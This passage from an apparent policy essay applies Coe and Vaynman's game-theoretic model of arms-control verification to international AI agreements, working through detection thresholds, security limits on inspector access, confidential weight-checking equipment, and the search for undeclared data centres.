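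In their model, one state monitors and another might secretly arm. In the terms used here, let *τ* be the chance that the Verifier detects an attempt to cheat in a given period, and *λ* the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. The Prover gains *G* if it succeeds and spends *k* on trying. *S* is the largest reward that the Verifier can offer for compliance, which the Prover loses if it is caught or if its success becomes obvious. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the Prover will comply if:

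(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The *transparency requirement* is the minimum detection chance the Verifier needs. With *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, it is 44%. If *G*, the value of success to the Prover, were 100 instead of 60, it would be 89%.

The *security requirement* sets an upper limit on access. As the Prover opens up, the Verifier learns more that it could use in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the Verifier would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If access up to that point gives only a 30% chance of detection and the Verifier needs 44%, no level of access satisfies both states, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

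Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in disputes over Iraq's weapons, in talks between the world wars and in the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections in the 1930s because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. States accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was mild.

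In the model, monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, so only states that cheat are punished. This is a gap in the theory that matters for AI, because with a hundred false alarms a year, the Prover could lose its reward while complying, and would have less reason to comply. A real agreement would need the kind of investigation described above before any penalty, and that investigation would require more access.

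Confidential checking aims to allow more access without more exposure. Equipment that reads M's weights and releases only a verdict could raise the chance of detection without showing the Verifier the model. In the example, if such equipment raised the security limit from 30% to 60%, any level of monitoring between 44% and 60% would suit both states. For declared data centres, this is a strong answer to Coe and Vaynman, provided both sides believe the equipment reveals only the verdict. A Prover that suspects a hidden transmitter will act as if the limit were still 30%.

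It is a weaker answer for information other than the computation itself. The Verifier has to know where the declared sites are and roughly how many chips they hold, and both facts would help in planning an attack. Daley adds that better AI analysis makes the problem worse, because it can extract more unintended information from the same records. Analysis that helps catch cheating may therefore also make the Prover less willing to share the data.

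Confidential checking helps least in the search for undeclared sites. Inspectors would most want to enter the buildings the Prover has tried hardest to hide, and many of those will be military bases or laboratories with legitimate secrets unrelated to AI. The host could cover sensitive objects and let inspectors measure only power and cooling, but the covers might also hide racks of chips. Interviews have a similar problem, since nobody can limit what an engineer reveals to a pass or fail result.

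States could reduce the need for such visits by limiting only what they can see from outside, as they did with warships. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses hundreds of megawatts and is very hard to hide. If an agreement covered only projects on that scale, inspectors could do most of their searching with satellites and chip records, and would rarely need to enter a secret building. But the agreement would not limit smaller projects, including some that could become dangerous as AI needs less computing to reach the same capability.
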